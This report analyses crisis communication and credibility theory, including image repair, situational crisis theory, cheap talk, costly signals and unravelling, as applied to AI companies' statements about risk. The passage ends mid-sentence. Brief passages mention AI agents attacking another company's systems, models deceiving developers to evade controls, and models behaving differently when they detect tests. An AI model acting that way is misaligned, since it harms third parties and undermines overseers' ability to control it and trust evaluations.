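# Crisis communications by AI companies, and whether their statements about AI risk can be trusted

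## Crisis communication, trust and the AI companies

Crisis communication is what an organisation says and does in public when an event threatens its reputation. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) face such events when their products cause harm, such as a chatbot giving a user dangerous advice, and when people doubt that the companies mean what they say about safety. In both cases, whether a company's message wins trust is a separate question from whether it deserves trust, because a skilful message can win undeserved trust and an accurate one can fail to convince anybody.

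The standard definitions come from W. Timothy Coombs, a communication scholar. According to *Parameters for Crisis Communication* (Coombs, 2010), an organisation is in crisis when people believe that something unpredictable has happened which goes against what its stakeholders expect of it and could badly damage its performance. Stakeholders are the people with an interest in what the organisation does, such as customers, staff, investors and neighbours. They expect, for example, that trains will not derail and that milk will not sicken children. Coombs reserves the word "crisis" for serious events and calls the rest incidents. AI companies use these terms more loosely. In August 2026 OpenAI gave the title "incident technical report" to its account of an attack that was a crisis by Coombs's definition. OpenAI's own AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using software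 tools, had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

Because the definition depends on perception, a false rumour can be a crisis, while a real harm is not yet one if nobody outside the company has noticed it. Coombs's examples include the rumours about racist remarks by the designer Tommy Hilfiger. A manager could therefore end a crisis, in this sense, merely by changing what people believe, though Coombs does not recommend it. He ranks harm to stakeholders as the gravest outcome of a crisis, and his later overview, *Crisis Management and Communications*, puts public safety ahead of reputation and money.

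Coombs defines crisis communication broadly, as "the collection, processing, and dissemination of information required to address a crisis situation". Before a crisis, an organisation gathers information about its risks and trains its spokespeople. During the crisis it responds, and afterwards it investigates and reports on what it has changed. Most research concerns the response, including the two best-known theories. William Benoit's image repair theory classifies what the accused say in their defence, and Coombs's situational crisis communication theory matches the response to how far the public blames the company. The period before a crisis is unusually important for AI companies, because they publish a great deal about harms that have not happened. In his overview, Coombs also distinguishes operational crises, which disrupt the business itself, from reputational ones. News that a developer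 has weakened a safety pledge does not immediately disrupt its operations or injure anyone, but it can lead the public to doubt everything else the company has promised.

### Trust and trustworthiness

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. The last condition fits AI well, because almost no user can see what happens inside a developer. Under this definition, using a product is weak evidence of trust, because people cooperate with those they distrust when little is at stake or when they have no alternative. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe may distrust the company that made it.

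Mayer and colleagues say people base trust on the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a company may be excellent at training AI models and poor at securing its computers. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party wants to do good for the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable, and people judge it partly by whether actions match words. A firm that consistently pursues profit above all else lacks integrity in this sense unless the truster accepts that principle. These qualities can vary independently, so a developer might sincerely want to protect the public but not know how.

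This model describes one person trusting another. Gillespie and Dietz (2009), in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, applied it to organisations, but they were writing about employees' trust in their employer. Scholars disagree about how much goodwill matters to a wider public with no personal tie to the company. Poppo and Schepker, quoted in Fuoli's *Repairing public trust after a crisis*, thought it unlikely to be central, while Fuoli's own work with Paradis treats it as a key dimension of trust. For AI, the second view looks more plausible, because when a developer asks the public to live with a risk of catastrophe, people have reason to ask whose interests it puts first.

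Mayer and colleagues use "trustworthiness" to mean ability, benevolence and integrity as the truster perceives them. The philosopher Onora O'Neill uses it to mean whether someone actually deserves trust. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she says that trust is our response to others, and that we have to judge their trustworthiness by asking whether they are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. People who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much, so O'Neill would aim for more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else. In her sense, a company is trustworthy about AI risk if it makes accurate statements and keeps its promises, whether or not anybody believes it. She doesn't list goodwill, and it can be left out when judging a statement, because a company that tells the truth only for fear of a lawsuit is still telling the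 truth.

O'Neill thinks opinion polls are a poor guide to trust, because a sensible person who is asked "do you trust teachers?" will answer "to do what?" *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the American public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The question specifies a task, but it groups all the companies together. O'Neill's example of better evidence is the shop where she buys her socks, which she trusts because it has made itself vulnerable to her by taking them back without questions. Much of the argument about AI companies is over whether they have made themselves vulnerable in a comparable way.

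### The companies and where they speak

The companies whose statements matter most are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind builds Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; Microsoft, which trains its own models and sells products that run on OpenAI's; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which makes Grok. Such companies are usually called frontier developers, meaning that they build the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's Senate Bill 53, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million.

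When these companies discuss risk, they distinguish misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to cause harm, from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developer or user intended. They discuss risk in at least seven places, which differ in who reads them and how likely someone is to catch an error.

| Channel | What it contains | Main readers | Who can check it |
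|---|---|---|---|
| Statements to the press | Replies to reporters, comments by spokespeople | General public, investors | Reporters, and insiders willing to talk to them |
| Incident reports | The company's account of a failure, its cause and the remedy | Customers, security specialists, officials | The victim, and investigators whom the company lets in |
| System cards | Tests, risks and safeguards of a single model | Researchers, business customers, specialist journalists | Outside evaluators, for tests they can repeat or attend |
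| Safety frameworks | The policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards | Officials, researchers, campaigners | Anyone, for changes in the text; insiders, for daily practice |
| Testimony | Answers to legislators and courts | Legislators, judges, the press | Opposing witnesses and lawyers; prosecutors, if a witness knowingly lies |
| Executives' essays | Forecasts and arguments about the future of AI | Staff and recruits, policymakers, investors | Nobody in particular, since much of it is opinion |
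| Advertising | Claims about products and about the company's character | Consumers, business buyers | Consumer-protection agencies, competitors |

Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft also describe risks in the annual reports that US-listed companies must file. Shareholders can sue them over false statements in those reports.

Two of these documents are specific to AI. A developer publishes a system card with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a company's published policy for models it may not have built yet, committing it to certain safeguards if a model turns out to be capable of a certain harm. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, counts 12 companies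 that published or updated a framework in 2025 and notes that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary. The *Second key update* (2025), from the same series, describes implementation as mixed.

Senate Bill 53 makes part of this compulsory. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and explain any material change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved, which it can do in a system card. The act also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. California's Attorney General enforces the act through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A false sentence in a system card can therefore lead to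 a penalty, but the company may redact trade secrets, and an outsider who suspects a falsehood still has to find evidence.

The act does less to inform the public about incidents. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent danger to life. The public cannot obtain those reports through the state's public records law, but gets an anonymized annual summary starting in 2027. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. If an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, injures nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage, the event qualifies only if the model deceived its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk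 of catastrophe. The act leaves developers and victims to decide whether to tell the public about lesser events.

### How AI differs from earlier industries

Tobacco and oil companies played down the dangers of their products for decades, whereas AI developers have publicly warned about theirs. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that listed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some of their conduct is consistent with this warning. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

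The same statement about AI risk can make people suspect a company of either understating or overstating the danger. AI developers have sales to protect, so they have the same motive to understate danger that cigarette companies had. But they may also gain from overstating it, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful, and because talk of remote catastrophe can draw attention away from present harms.

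Outsiders can seldom check AI companies' statements about risk for themselves. Anyone can buy a car and crash-test it, but someone questioning a public chatbot cannot see its training, the unreleased versions or the logs of what agents did during testing. In *Unmitigated?*, a study of what large companies disclose about AI, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out that regulators and researchers cannot see how a company handles AI risk internally, which leaves public disclosure as one of the few signals. They acknowledge that this signal is imperfect, since a company can manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention a risk and do nothing. They take some hope from climate reporting, because after the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. The comparison is limited because emissions can be measured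 in standard units, while there is no agreed measure of the chance that a model will escape its developer's control.

Most of the events at issue have not happened. Saeri and colleagues note that many AI risks have no base rate, or record of how often they occur, and that the systems change too quickly for past incidents to predict future harm, so they relied on the judgement of 272 experts. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench useless measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for proof. Testing provides only some of the missing evidence. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a developer could miss a dangerous capability before release even if it reports its tests honestly.

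How far anyone can verify a statement about AI risk therefore depends on whether it reports a past event, makes a promise or predicts the future. Investigators with access can compare an incident report with the logs, and anyone can compare a dated promise with what the company had done by that date. But an executive's estimate that the chance of catastrophe is one in ten can't be checked in time for the answer to be useful. People can only judge it by the reasoning behind it, the speaker's record on earlier claims that can now be checked, and whether the company acts as if it believes the estimate.

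### Kinds of evidence

Theories of crisis response predict which messages will repair a reputation, and theories of signalling explain when a listener has reason to believe a message. Experimenters test such predictions by giving people accounts of a crisis and varying the company's reply. They can isolate the effect of an apology or an early disclosure, but often with invented companies and readers who have no stake in the crisis. Polls cover real companies but are worse at separating causes, and neither method can show whether a company told the truth.

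The fullest evidence on whether companies' public statements can be trusted comes from the tobacco, oil and social media industries, where researchers can compare leaked or court-released internal documents with public statements from the same years. These documents show in detail how those firms deceived the public, but they are a poor guide to how common deception is elsewhere. For AI companies, analysts can code published documents to establish which risks a company mentions and which it omits. Checking whether a company kept its promises tests its conduct, but only if the promises were specific enough to break. Records of lobbying and political spending show what a company will spend money to obtain, which may or may not be consistent with its warnings.

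Case reports can reconstruct who knew what and when during a crisis, but much of the detail comes from the company under suspicion. Employees and lawsuits are other sources of evidence. Employees have seen how the company's policies work in practice, though some have grievances and others hold shares. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over internal documents during discovery, but the lawyers choose which ones to show the court.

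## Theories of how companies answer a crisis and when their word can be believed

Managers in a crisis draw mostly on communication scholars' research into which replies protect a reputation. The public will learn more from economists' and sociologists' research on when to believe someone who might gain by misleading us.

### Image repair

Benoit (1997) argues in *Image repair discourse and crisis communication* that a company's image is in danger only if an audience believes that the company is responsible for an act and that the act is offensive. The company can try to weaken either belief, or it can admit fault and ask for forgiveness. An audience may also hold a company responsible for something it encouraged, permitted or failed to do. This applies well to AI developers, who often don't commit the harmful act themselves but did build the system and decide who could use it.

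Benoit sorts the possible replies into five strategies. The invented replies below all answer the accusation that a company's chatbot told a heart patient to double the dose of a medicine, and that the patient ended up in hospital.

| Strategy | What the company does | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Rejects the charge, or blames somebody else | "Our chatbot never gave this advice. The screenshot comes from an unofficial copy of our app." |
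| Evading responsibility | Claims that it lacked control or information, or that it meant well | "The user had got round our medical safeguards, and we had no way of knowing." |
| Reducing offensiveness | Makes the act look less bad | "The chatbot answers millions of health questions a week, and serious errors are extremely rare." |
| Corrective action | Repairs the damage or prevents a repetition | "The chatbot now refuses to suggest any change of dose." |
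| Mortification | Admits fault and asks for forgiveness | "We released this feature before it was ready, and we ask the patient to forgive us." |

Several of these strategies have variants. Someone evading responsibility can say that they were provoked, that they lacked the relevant facts, that the act was an accident, or that they meant well. When the American retailer Sears faced charges of fraud in its car repair shops, its chairman called the mistakes "inadvertent" and said the company would never intentionally violate its customers' trust. Sears also described unneeded repairs as preventative maintenance, a variant of reducing offensiveness that Benoit calls differentiation. In another variant, transcendence, the accused puts the act in a more favourable context, as when a firm that experiments on animals points to the benefits for people. An AI developer can do the same by setting the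 harm from a chatbot against the diseases that AI might help to cure.

Benoit thinks a company at fault should probably admit it immediately, both because it is the right thing to do and because a false denial can badly damage the company's credibility once the truth emerges. He concedes that a confession may invite lawsuits, and leaves the company to decide whether it cares more about its image or about avoiding litigation. He also warns against giving contradictory messages to different audiences. AI developers risk appearing to do this because they tell customers that their products are reliable and legislators that later versions could be catastrophic. Both claims can be true, since they concern different systems, but they sound inconsistent to someone who reads only the headlines.

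Benoit drew his advice mainly from case studies, in which a critic examines what a company said and looks for signs that it worked, such as a change in press coverage. Coombs objects that such conclusions are speculative and that Benoit doesn't connect his strategies to types of crisis. Experimenters have since compared the strategies directly, with conflicting results. Reducing offensiveness did best in the product-harm experiment reported in *Prescribing versus describing*, while *No Excuses* presents an empirical case for mortification and corrective action.

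### Matching the response to the blame

Coombs set out situational crisis communication theory (SCCT) in detail in 2007. He based it on attribution theory, the psychologist Bernard Weiner's account of how people explain events. When something bad and unexpected happens, people look for a cause. They tend to feel anger if they hold somebody responsible and sympathy if they do not. Coombs infers that the more the public blames an organisation, the more its reputation will suffer, and so the more responsibility it should accept in its reply.

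Coombs puts public safety ahead of reputation, so in his theory managers must first tell people how to protect themselves. They must then help people cope by explaining what happened and what the company is doing about it, and by expressing concern for victims. In the chatbot case, the company would first tell patients not to change a dose without asking a doctor.

Managers then work out how much blame to expect, beginning with the type of crisis. In a victim crisis, such as a natural disaster, a false rumour or an outsider's tampering with a product, people hardly blame the organisation. They blame it a little for an accidental crisis, such as an unintended technical failure, and strongly for a preventable crisis, in which staff made an avoidable error or managers knowingly took a risk. Coombs's 2007 article calls this last group "intentional", although it includes human error. The chatbot's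 bad advice could be any of the three. It would be a victim crisis if a hacker had altered the model, an accidental crisis if the model had failed in a way that careful testing would have missed, and a preventable crisis if managers had ignored their own testers' warnings.

Next, managers consider whether the organisation has had similar crises before and whether it has treated people badly in other ways. A history of either leads the public to blame the organisation more for the present crisis, and also damages its reputation directly. Coombs therefore recommends that managers treat a victim crisis as if it were accidental, and an accidental one as if it were preventable. A developer whose chatbot gave dangerous medical advice last year can't expect the public to accept a second case this year as an isolated mishap.

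The last step is to choose a response. "Diminish" responses are excuses, which play down the company's control over events, and justifications, which play down the damage. "Rebuild" responses are compensation and full apology.

| Type of crisis | No similar crisis before, neutral or good reputation | Similar crises before, or a bad reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Protective information, explanation and concern are enough | Diminish |
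| Accidental | Diminish | Rebuild |
| Preventable | Rebuild | Rebuild |

Coombs recommends "deny" responses, which include attacking the accuser and naming a scapegoat, mainly for false rumours and for charges of improper conduct that the company can rebut. In "bolster" responses, which supplement the others, the company recalls its past good works, praises people who helped, or points out that it is a victim too. Coombs advises against mixing denial with excuses or apologies, since a company that denies an event and then apologises for it undermines both statements.

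Coombs argues that a full apology is not always the safest choice, because apologies and compensation are expensive. He cites experiments in which a full apology for an accident protected the company no better than an excuse with an expression of concern for the victims. He adds that doing more than necessary can convince people that the crisis is worse than they thought.

This gives managers a financial motive to call a crisis accidental. A developer that says "the model behaved in an unexpected way" is presenting its crisis as an accident, for which Coombs recommends an excuse. Coombs expects journalists to settle in most cases whether a crisis was accidental, and the public to adopt the version from the more credible source. But the evidence of whether an AI company's staff expected the behaviour is in test records and internal warnings, which journalists rarely see. AI developers have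 also weakened this excuse by publishing warnings that their models might deceive people or evade controls, although a particular case may still surprise them.

### Disclosing bad news first

SCCT deals more with what a company says than with when it says it. Stealing thunder means disclosing one's own bad news before anyone else does. Researchers took the idea from the courtroom, where a lawyer may mention a client's criminal record before the other side can reveal it.

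Disclosing a problem before others do might work for several reasons. People may take the disclosure as a sign of honesty and give more credit to whatever else the company says. They may assume that no company would volunteer something terrible, and so judge the problem less serious. Journalists may lose interest in a story they cannot break. The company can also describe the event in its own terms before a critic does. Which explanation is right matters to the public, because disclosure that works by making a problem seem small may mislead people when the problem is in fact large.

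A company can also steal thunder while leaving out part of the story, for example by announcing that its chatbot gave dangerous advice without mentioning that its testers had predicted it. Disclosure is better evidence of honesty if the news would otherwise have stayed secret. If a reporter already has the internal emails and will publish tomorrow, a dishonest company is nearly as likely as an honest one to disclose today. The public usually doesn't know whether a reporter was about to publish.

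### The Tylenol recall

Textbooks on crisis communication often cite Johnson & Johnson's 1982 Tylenol recall as the model of corrective action. Seven people in the Chicago area had died after taking capsules of the painkiller that someone had filled with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson warned the public and stopped its advertising. It first withdrew particular batches, then recalled about 31 million bottles nationwide at a cost of roughly $100 million. It later brought the capsules back in tamper-resistant packaging, and within about a year Tylenol had regained most of its lost market share.

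The Tylenol case is a weak basis for general rules, mainly because Johnson & Johnson had not poisoned anybody. Benoit says the company successfully denied responsibility and shifted the blame to an unknown and presumably insane person, and he counts the new packaging as a corrective measure by an innocent company. Coombs lists product tampering among victim crises. An AI developer whose own system causes harm is in a worse position, and an equally generous response might look like an admission of guilt.

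A single case also cannot show which part of the response worked. Johnson & Johnson had a good reputation before the crisis, and within a few months it recalled the product, changed the packaging and campaigned to win back customers. People also remember the case because the brand recovered, whereas a firm that recalled everything and went bankrupt would not have become a textbook example. The 1982 measures did not end the danger, and the company phased out the capsules only after a second poisoning in 1986.

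Anyone who bought Tylenol after the relaunch could see the seal on the bottle, but a chatbot's user has no comparable way to check a developer's announcement that it has retrained the model. One good answer is little evidence of how the model will respond to other questions.

### The objection about truth

The main objection to image repair and SCCT is that they help companies protect their reputations regardless of whether what the companies say is true. Benoit writes that in judging an accusation "perceptions are more important than reality". Page (2018) observes in a doctoral dissertation, *Measuring a World in Crisis*, that research on reputation repair concentrates on symbolic strategies. Under Coombs's matching rules alone, the recommended response depends on how much the public blames the company, so a firm that hid its negligence well enough to make a disaster look like an accident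 would get the same recommendation as a firm that really had an accident.

Benoit intended his classification of five image restoration strategies for critics of corporate messages as well as for the people who write them, and a reader who knows the strategies will recognise them more easily in a press release. Burns and Bruner argued that he concentrated too much on the speaker. In *Another visit to the theory of image restoration strategies* (2000), Benoit repeated that what counts is the audience's belief, but agreed that audiences may watch whether a company keeps its promises. His example is Exxon, which called its cleanup swift and competent after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Evidence from outside the company showed the public that the cleanup was neither. Coombs puts the safety of stakeholders first and says managers need solid evidence before they play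 down a crisis.

Benoit replies that honesty is prudent because companies that lie tend to be found out. This argument is good where outsiders can see the facts, as they could on the Alaskan coast, but weaker for claims about unreleased AI models, which outsiders may never be able to check. Coombs's requirement that managers put stakeholders first is a moral one, so it applies even when no one would detect a violation, but his theory gives no way to tell whether a manager has followed it.

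Robert Ulmer, Timothy Sellnow and Matthew Seeger's theory, the discourse of renewal, asks organisations to learn from a crisis, communicate ethically, look to the future rather than defend the past, and inspire people to rebuild. One of their standard examples is Malden Mills, a Massachusetts textile maker whose factory burned down in 1995. Its owner, Aaron Feuerstein, promised to rebuild and kept paying his idle workers for months. The company still filed for bankruptcy in 2001, so the case is better evidence that he acted ethically than that acting this way is profitable.

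Unlike the older theories, the discourse of renewal makes honesty part of the method. But Ulmer and Sellnow accept that questions of blame may take second place to an optimistic account of recovery, so a developer that had ignored warnings could evade responsibility by talking about the lessons it had learned. Ulmer and his colleagues also write for managers who already want to behave well. Theories of credibility address how outsiders can tell whether a manager is one of them.

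### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not itself leave the speaker worse off and nobody can verify it. A careless company can then make the same statements as a careful one. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, shows that how much a listener can still learn from such a message depends on how closely the two parties' interests agree.

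Suppose that the danger of a new AI model lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that the developer knows the value but the regulator doesn't. The regulator wants to set the strictness of the rules equal to the danger, while the developer wants the rules to be laxer by 0.1. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the rules and its own ideal. If the regulator believed exact figures, a developer with a model at 0.6 would report 0.5. The regulator can foresee this, so exact figures aren't credible.

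A vaguer message can be credible. In the most informative outcome, the developer says only whether the danger is below or above 0.7, and the regulator sets strictness at the middle of that range, 0.35 or 0.85. A developer whose model is exactly at 0.7 prefers a strictness of 0.6, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Developers with safer models do better by saying "below", and those with more dangerous models do better by saying "above", so nobody gains from lying. If the developer's preferred strictness differs from the regulator's by 0.25 or more, no message is credible.

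Even unverifiable talk can therefore be informative when the speaker shares some of the listener's interests. No developer wants a catastrophe for which it would be blamed, so a developer with sales to protect may be believable when it says a model is very dangerous, but much less so when it says the danger is low rather than moderate. The conclusion reverses for a company that gains by exaggerating the danger. If the developer wanted the regulator to act as though the danger were 0.1 higher than it is, the dividing line would move to 0.3, and a statement that the model is nearly harmless would be the more precise message. Crawford and Sobel assume that the listener knows which way the speaker leans, but people disagree about which way AI companies lean.

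### Costly signals

A speaker who wants to be believed can do something that would not be worthwhile for a dishonest speaker. Michael Spence developed this idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, some workers produce 1 unit and the rest produce 2, and employers can't tell them apart. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y but costs the others only y/2, because they find studying easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has at least a required amount of education and 1 to everybody else. If the requirement is 1.5, a less productive worker who studied would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 available without studying. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 and therefore studies. Education identifies the more productive workers even though, in this example, it teaches them nothing useful. The method fails if the requirement is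 below 1, because everybody studies, or above 2, because nobody does.

The signal works because its cost differs between the two groups. GreaterWrong's *Signaling*, an entry on a mirror of the LessWrong forum, defines signalling as an action that is more likely or less costly if the information is true. Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care* describes a variant for disputes between countries. Economic sanctions hurt the country that imposes them, so only a country that cares a great deal about the issue will accept the loss. Expense alone is not enough in either case. A careless AI company with billions in revenue could afford an expensive safety laboratory, and would build one if the publicity were worth more than the laboratory cost.

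Political scientists took up costly signals because states can face disaster when they misjudge each other's intentions. According to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, war can result when credible signals are impossible. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Most of the brief concerns governments, but one of its three case studies covers companies that release large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots.

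Imbrie, Daniels and Toner define costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down. They distinguish four mechanisms. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment that it would be embarrassed to break, such as a promise to have its models tested. It can sink costs at the outset, for example by investing heavily in testing facilities. It can accept installment costs, which continue into the future, such as those of ongoing verification of its systems. Reducible costs also come at the outset, but the company may recover them later. For example, money spent on making models easier to interpret could eventually produce a better product.

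These mechanisms differ in how well they would separate careful companies from careless ones. A public commitment binds a company only as much as breaking it would be embarrassing, and the embarrassment may be slight if nobody notices or if competitors break theirs too. Reducible costs are weak evidence of care when the company expects to get its money back, because a careless company would make the same investment for profit. Installment costs are harder to fake, since a company must keep paying after the publicity has faded.

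Their corporate example of installment costs is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. They thought Anthropic had given up revenue it couldn't recover, and The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes their judgement that the delay showed a "willingness to avoid exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to provoke. They contrasted this with the system card OpenAI published for its model GPT-4 in 2023. Researchers found the card useful, but ChatGPT's spectacular launch a few months earlier had overshadowed it as a sign of OpenAI's caution.

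The comparison was contentious, partly because Toner sat on OpenAI's board. CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) recounts reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confronted her, complaining that the paper was too critical of OpenAI and too complimentary about Anthropic. His complaint doesn't show that the argument was wrong. A better reason for caution is that the evidence for Anthropic's motive comes largely from Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that the company lost the lead in consumer AI because of the delay, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. The loss is plausible, but nobody in 2022 knew how popular chatbots would become. Anthropic may therefore have given up much more than it expected to, and a signal shows commitment only to the extent of what the sender expected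 to lose.

People disagreed about the motive for a similar decision in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public, and gave access only to selected technology partners. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic had concluded that the model's ability to attack computer systems made a broad release irresponsible. Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", Axios reported. He runs a direct competitor, but his objection is valid in signalling theory, because a careless company might also withhold a model if doing so made the model look powerful and attracted business customers. To judge the signal, an outsider would have to know how much revenue Anthropic gave up and how much the publicity was worth.

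CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* acknowledges that signals can be unintentional or noisy, and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. It also notes a tension between transparency and security. The developer of a model that can break into computers may have good reasons to withhold the details that would prove its claims.

### When silence is informative

When a company's statements can be verified, listeners can also learn from what it leaves out, as Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981. Suppose the same laboratory tests the safety of ten companies' models and gives each company a different score from 1 to 10. Any company may publish its certificate, and none can forge one. If all ten stayed silent, customers would assume an average score of 5.5, so the companies with 6 or more would do better by publishing. Customers would then know that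 the silent companies scored between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, which gives the companies with 4 and 5 a reason to publish. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing, and customers can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

It works only if customers know that the company has a result, notice that it hasn't published it, and can rely on published results, and if publishing costs little. If companies could invent their scores, all ten would claim a 10, and customers couldn't tell them apart. Customers couldn't draw a firm conclusion from a missing score either, since a company willing to lie has no need to stay silent.

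For AI, several of these conditions fail at once. Companies devise many of their own tests, and a result that outsiders cannot reproduce is closer to an unverified claim than to verified evidence. A result may be missing because it was bad, because the company never ran the test, or because publishing the details would help criminals. The public therefore cannot easily distinguish a company with bad results from one with good reasons for silence. A company can also avoid bad results by choosing not to test. California's Senate Bill 53 helps a little. Its penalties for materially false statements about catastrophic risk make some disclosures more reliable, and its publication requirements let the public know when to expect a disclosure. Unravelling would be more likely if developers had to run the same tests and let outsiders confirm the results.

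### Policies that practice does not follow

A company may make a true statement about its policy and still mislead people about its conduct. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society regards them as proper. Having a recognised department or procedure brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not it improves the work. When official procedures get in the way of the work, organisations tend to keep them on paper while staff carry on as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers protect this arrangement by avoiding close inspection and assuming that everybody is acting in good faith.

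Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. The people who write an AI company's safety framework may believe every word of it, while the engineers racing to release the next model treat it as a formality. An outsider can't detect this by reading the framework, and needs to know who can stop a release and whether anyone has done so. Meyer and Rowan's argument is also a reason to be wary when every company in an industry adopts the same kind of policy. Once investors and officials expect a safety framework, a careless company has nearly as much reason to publish one as a careful company. Publishing one may still be worthwhile, because critics and employees can hold the company to a written policy.

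*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how AI companies signal good intentions, proposes assessing a signal's fakeability, or how easily a company could send it without performing the associated action. The paper also raises the problem that a signal's meaning can shift over time as perverse incentives take hold.

### A worked example

Bayes's rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives a way to calculate how far a company's act should change a reader's mind. In the following formula, P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given":

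P(careful | act) = P(careful) × P(act | careful) ÷ [P(careful) × P(act | careful) + P(careless) × P(act | careless)]

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is careful, and the developer apologises after an incident. The reader estimates that 95% of careful companies would apologise, and so would 90% of careless ones, because an apology takes little effort and public relations advisers recommend it. The apology then raises the reader's estimate that the developer is careful from 50% to about 51%, since (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

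Now suppose instead that the developer invites outside investigators to publish a report on the incident and gives up any right to veto it. The reader thinks that 60% of careful companies would do this, but only 10% of careless ones, because they have more to hide. If the reader started out thinking the developer was equally likely to be careful or careless, the probability that it is careful is now 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%. These figures are invented, and the reader would have to estimate real ones from how companies have behaved in the past.

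| What the developer does | Careful companies that would do it | Careless companies that would do it | Chance that the developer is careful, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Does not apologise | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| Accepts an outside report without a veto | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Refuses such a report | 40% | 90% | 31% |

Only the ratio between the two percentages affects the reader's estimate. A moving apology is no better evidence than a clumsy one if careless companies can hire the same writers. But a missing apology lowers the estimate considerably, because nearly every company apologises. An apology may also have value outside this calculation, for instance to the victim.

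What the reader already believes also matters. A reader who starts out thinking there is only a 10% chance that the company is careful would raise that to 40% on hearing that it had accepted the outside report, but would barely change it after an apology. Two people can therefore agree about the strength of the evidence and still disagree about the company.

The 86% comes from the company's willingness to accept the report, before anybody has read it. The investigators' findings are further evidence and could lower it. The same reasoning applies to an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator let inside a company to check its safety claims, as long as the company can't control what the assessor publishes. If careless companies found that they could safely accept such reports by choosing friendly investigators or limiting the records those investigators saw, the share of careless companies that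 accepted might rise from 10% to 50%. The reader who started at 50% would then move only to 55%.

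## Experiments and polls on what public trust responds to

Experimenters have tested whether an apology restores more trust than a denial, and whether organizations benefit from disclosing bad news early. Their results, along with opinion polls, also help readers judge two rival explanations of why people distrust AI companies.

### Apology and denial

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) ran the best-known experiments comparing apology with denial, reported in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*. They asked 200 students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a video of an interview in which the recruiter raised a rumour that the applicant had filed a tax return understating a client's income in her last job. Some heard that she had not known the tax code well enough, a failure of competence, and others that she had done it on purpose, a failure of integrity. The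 applicant then either admitted the error, apologised and promised that it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

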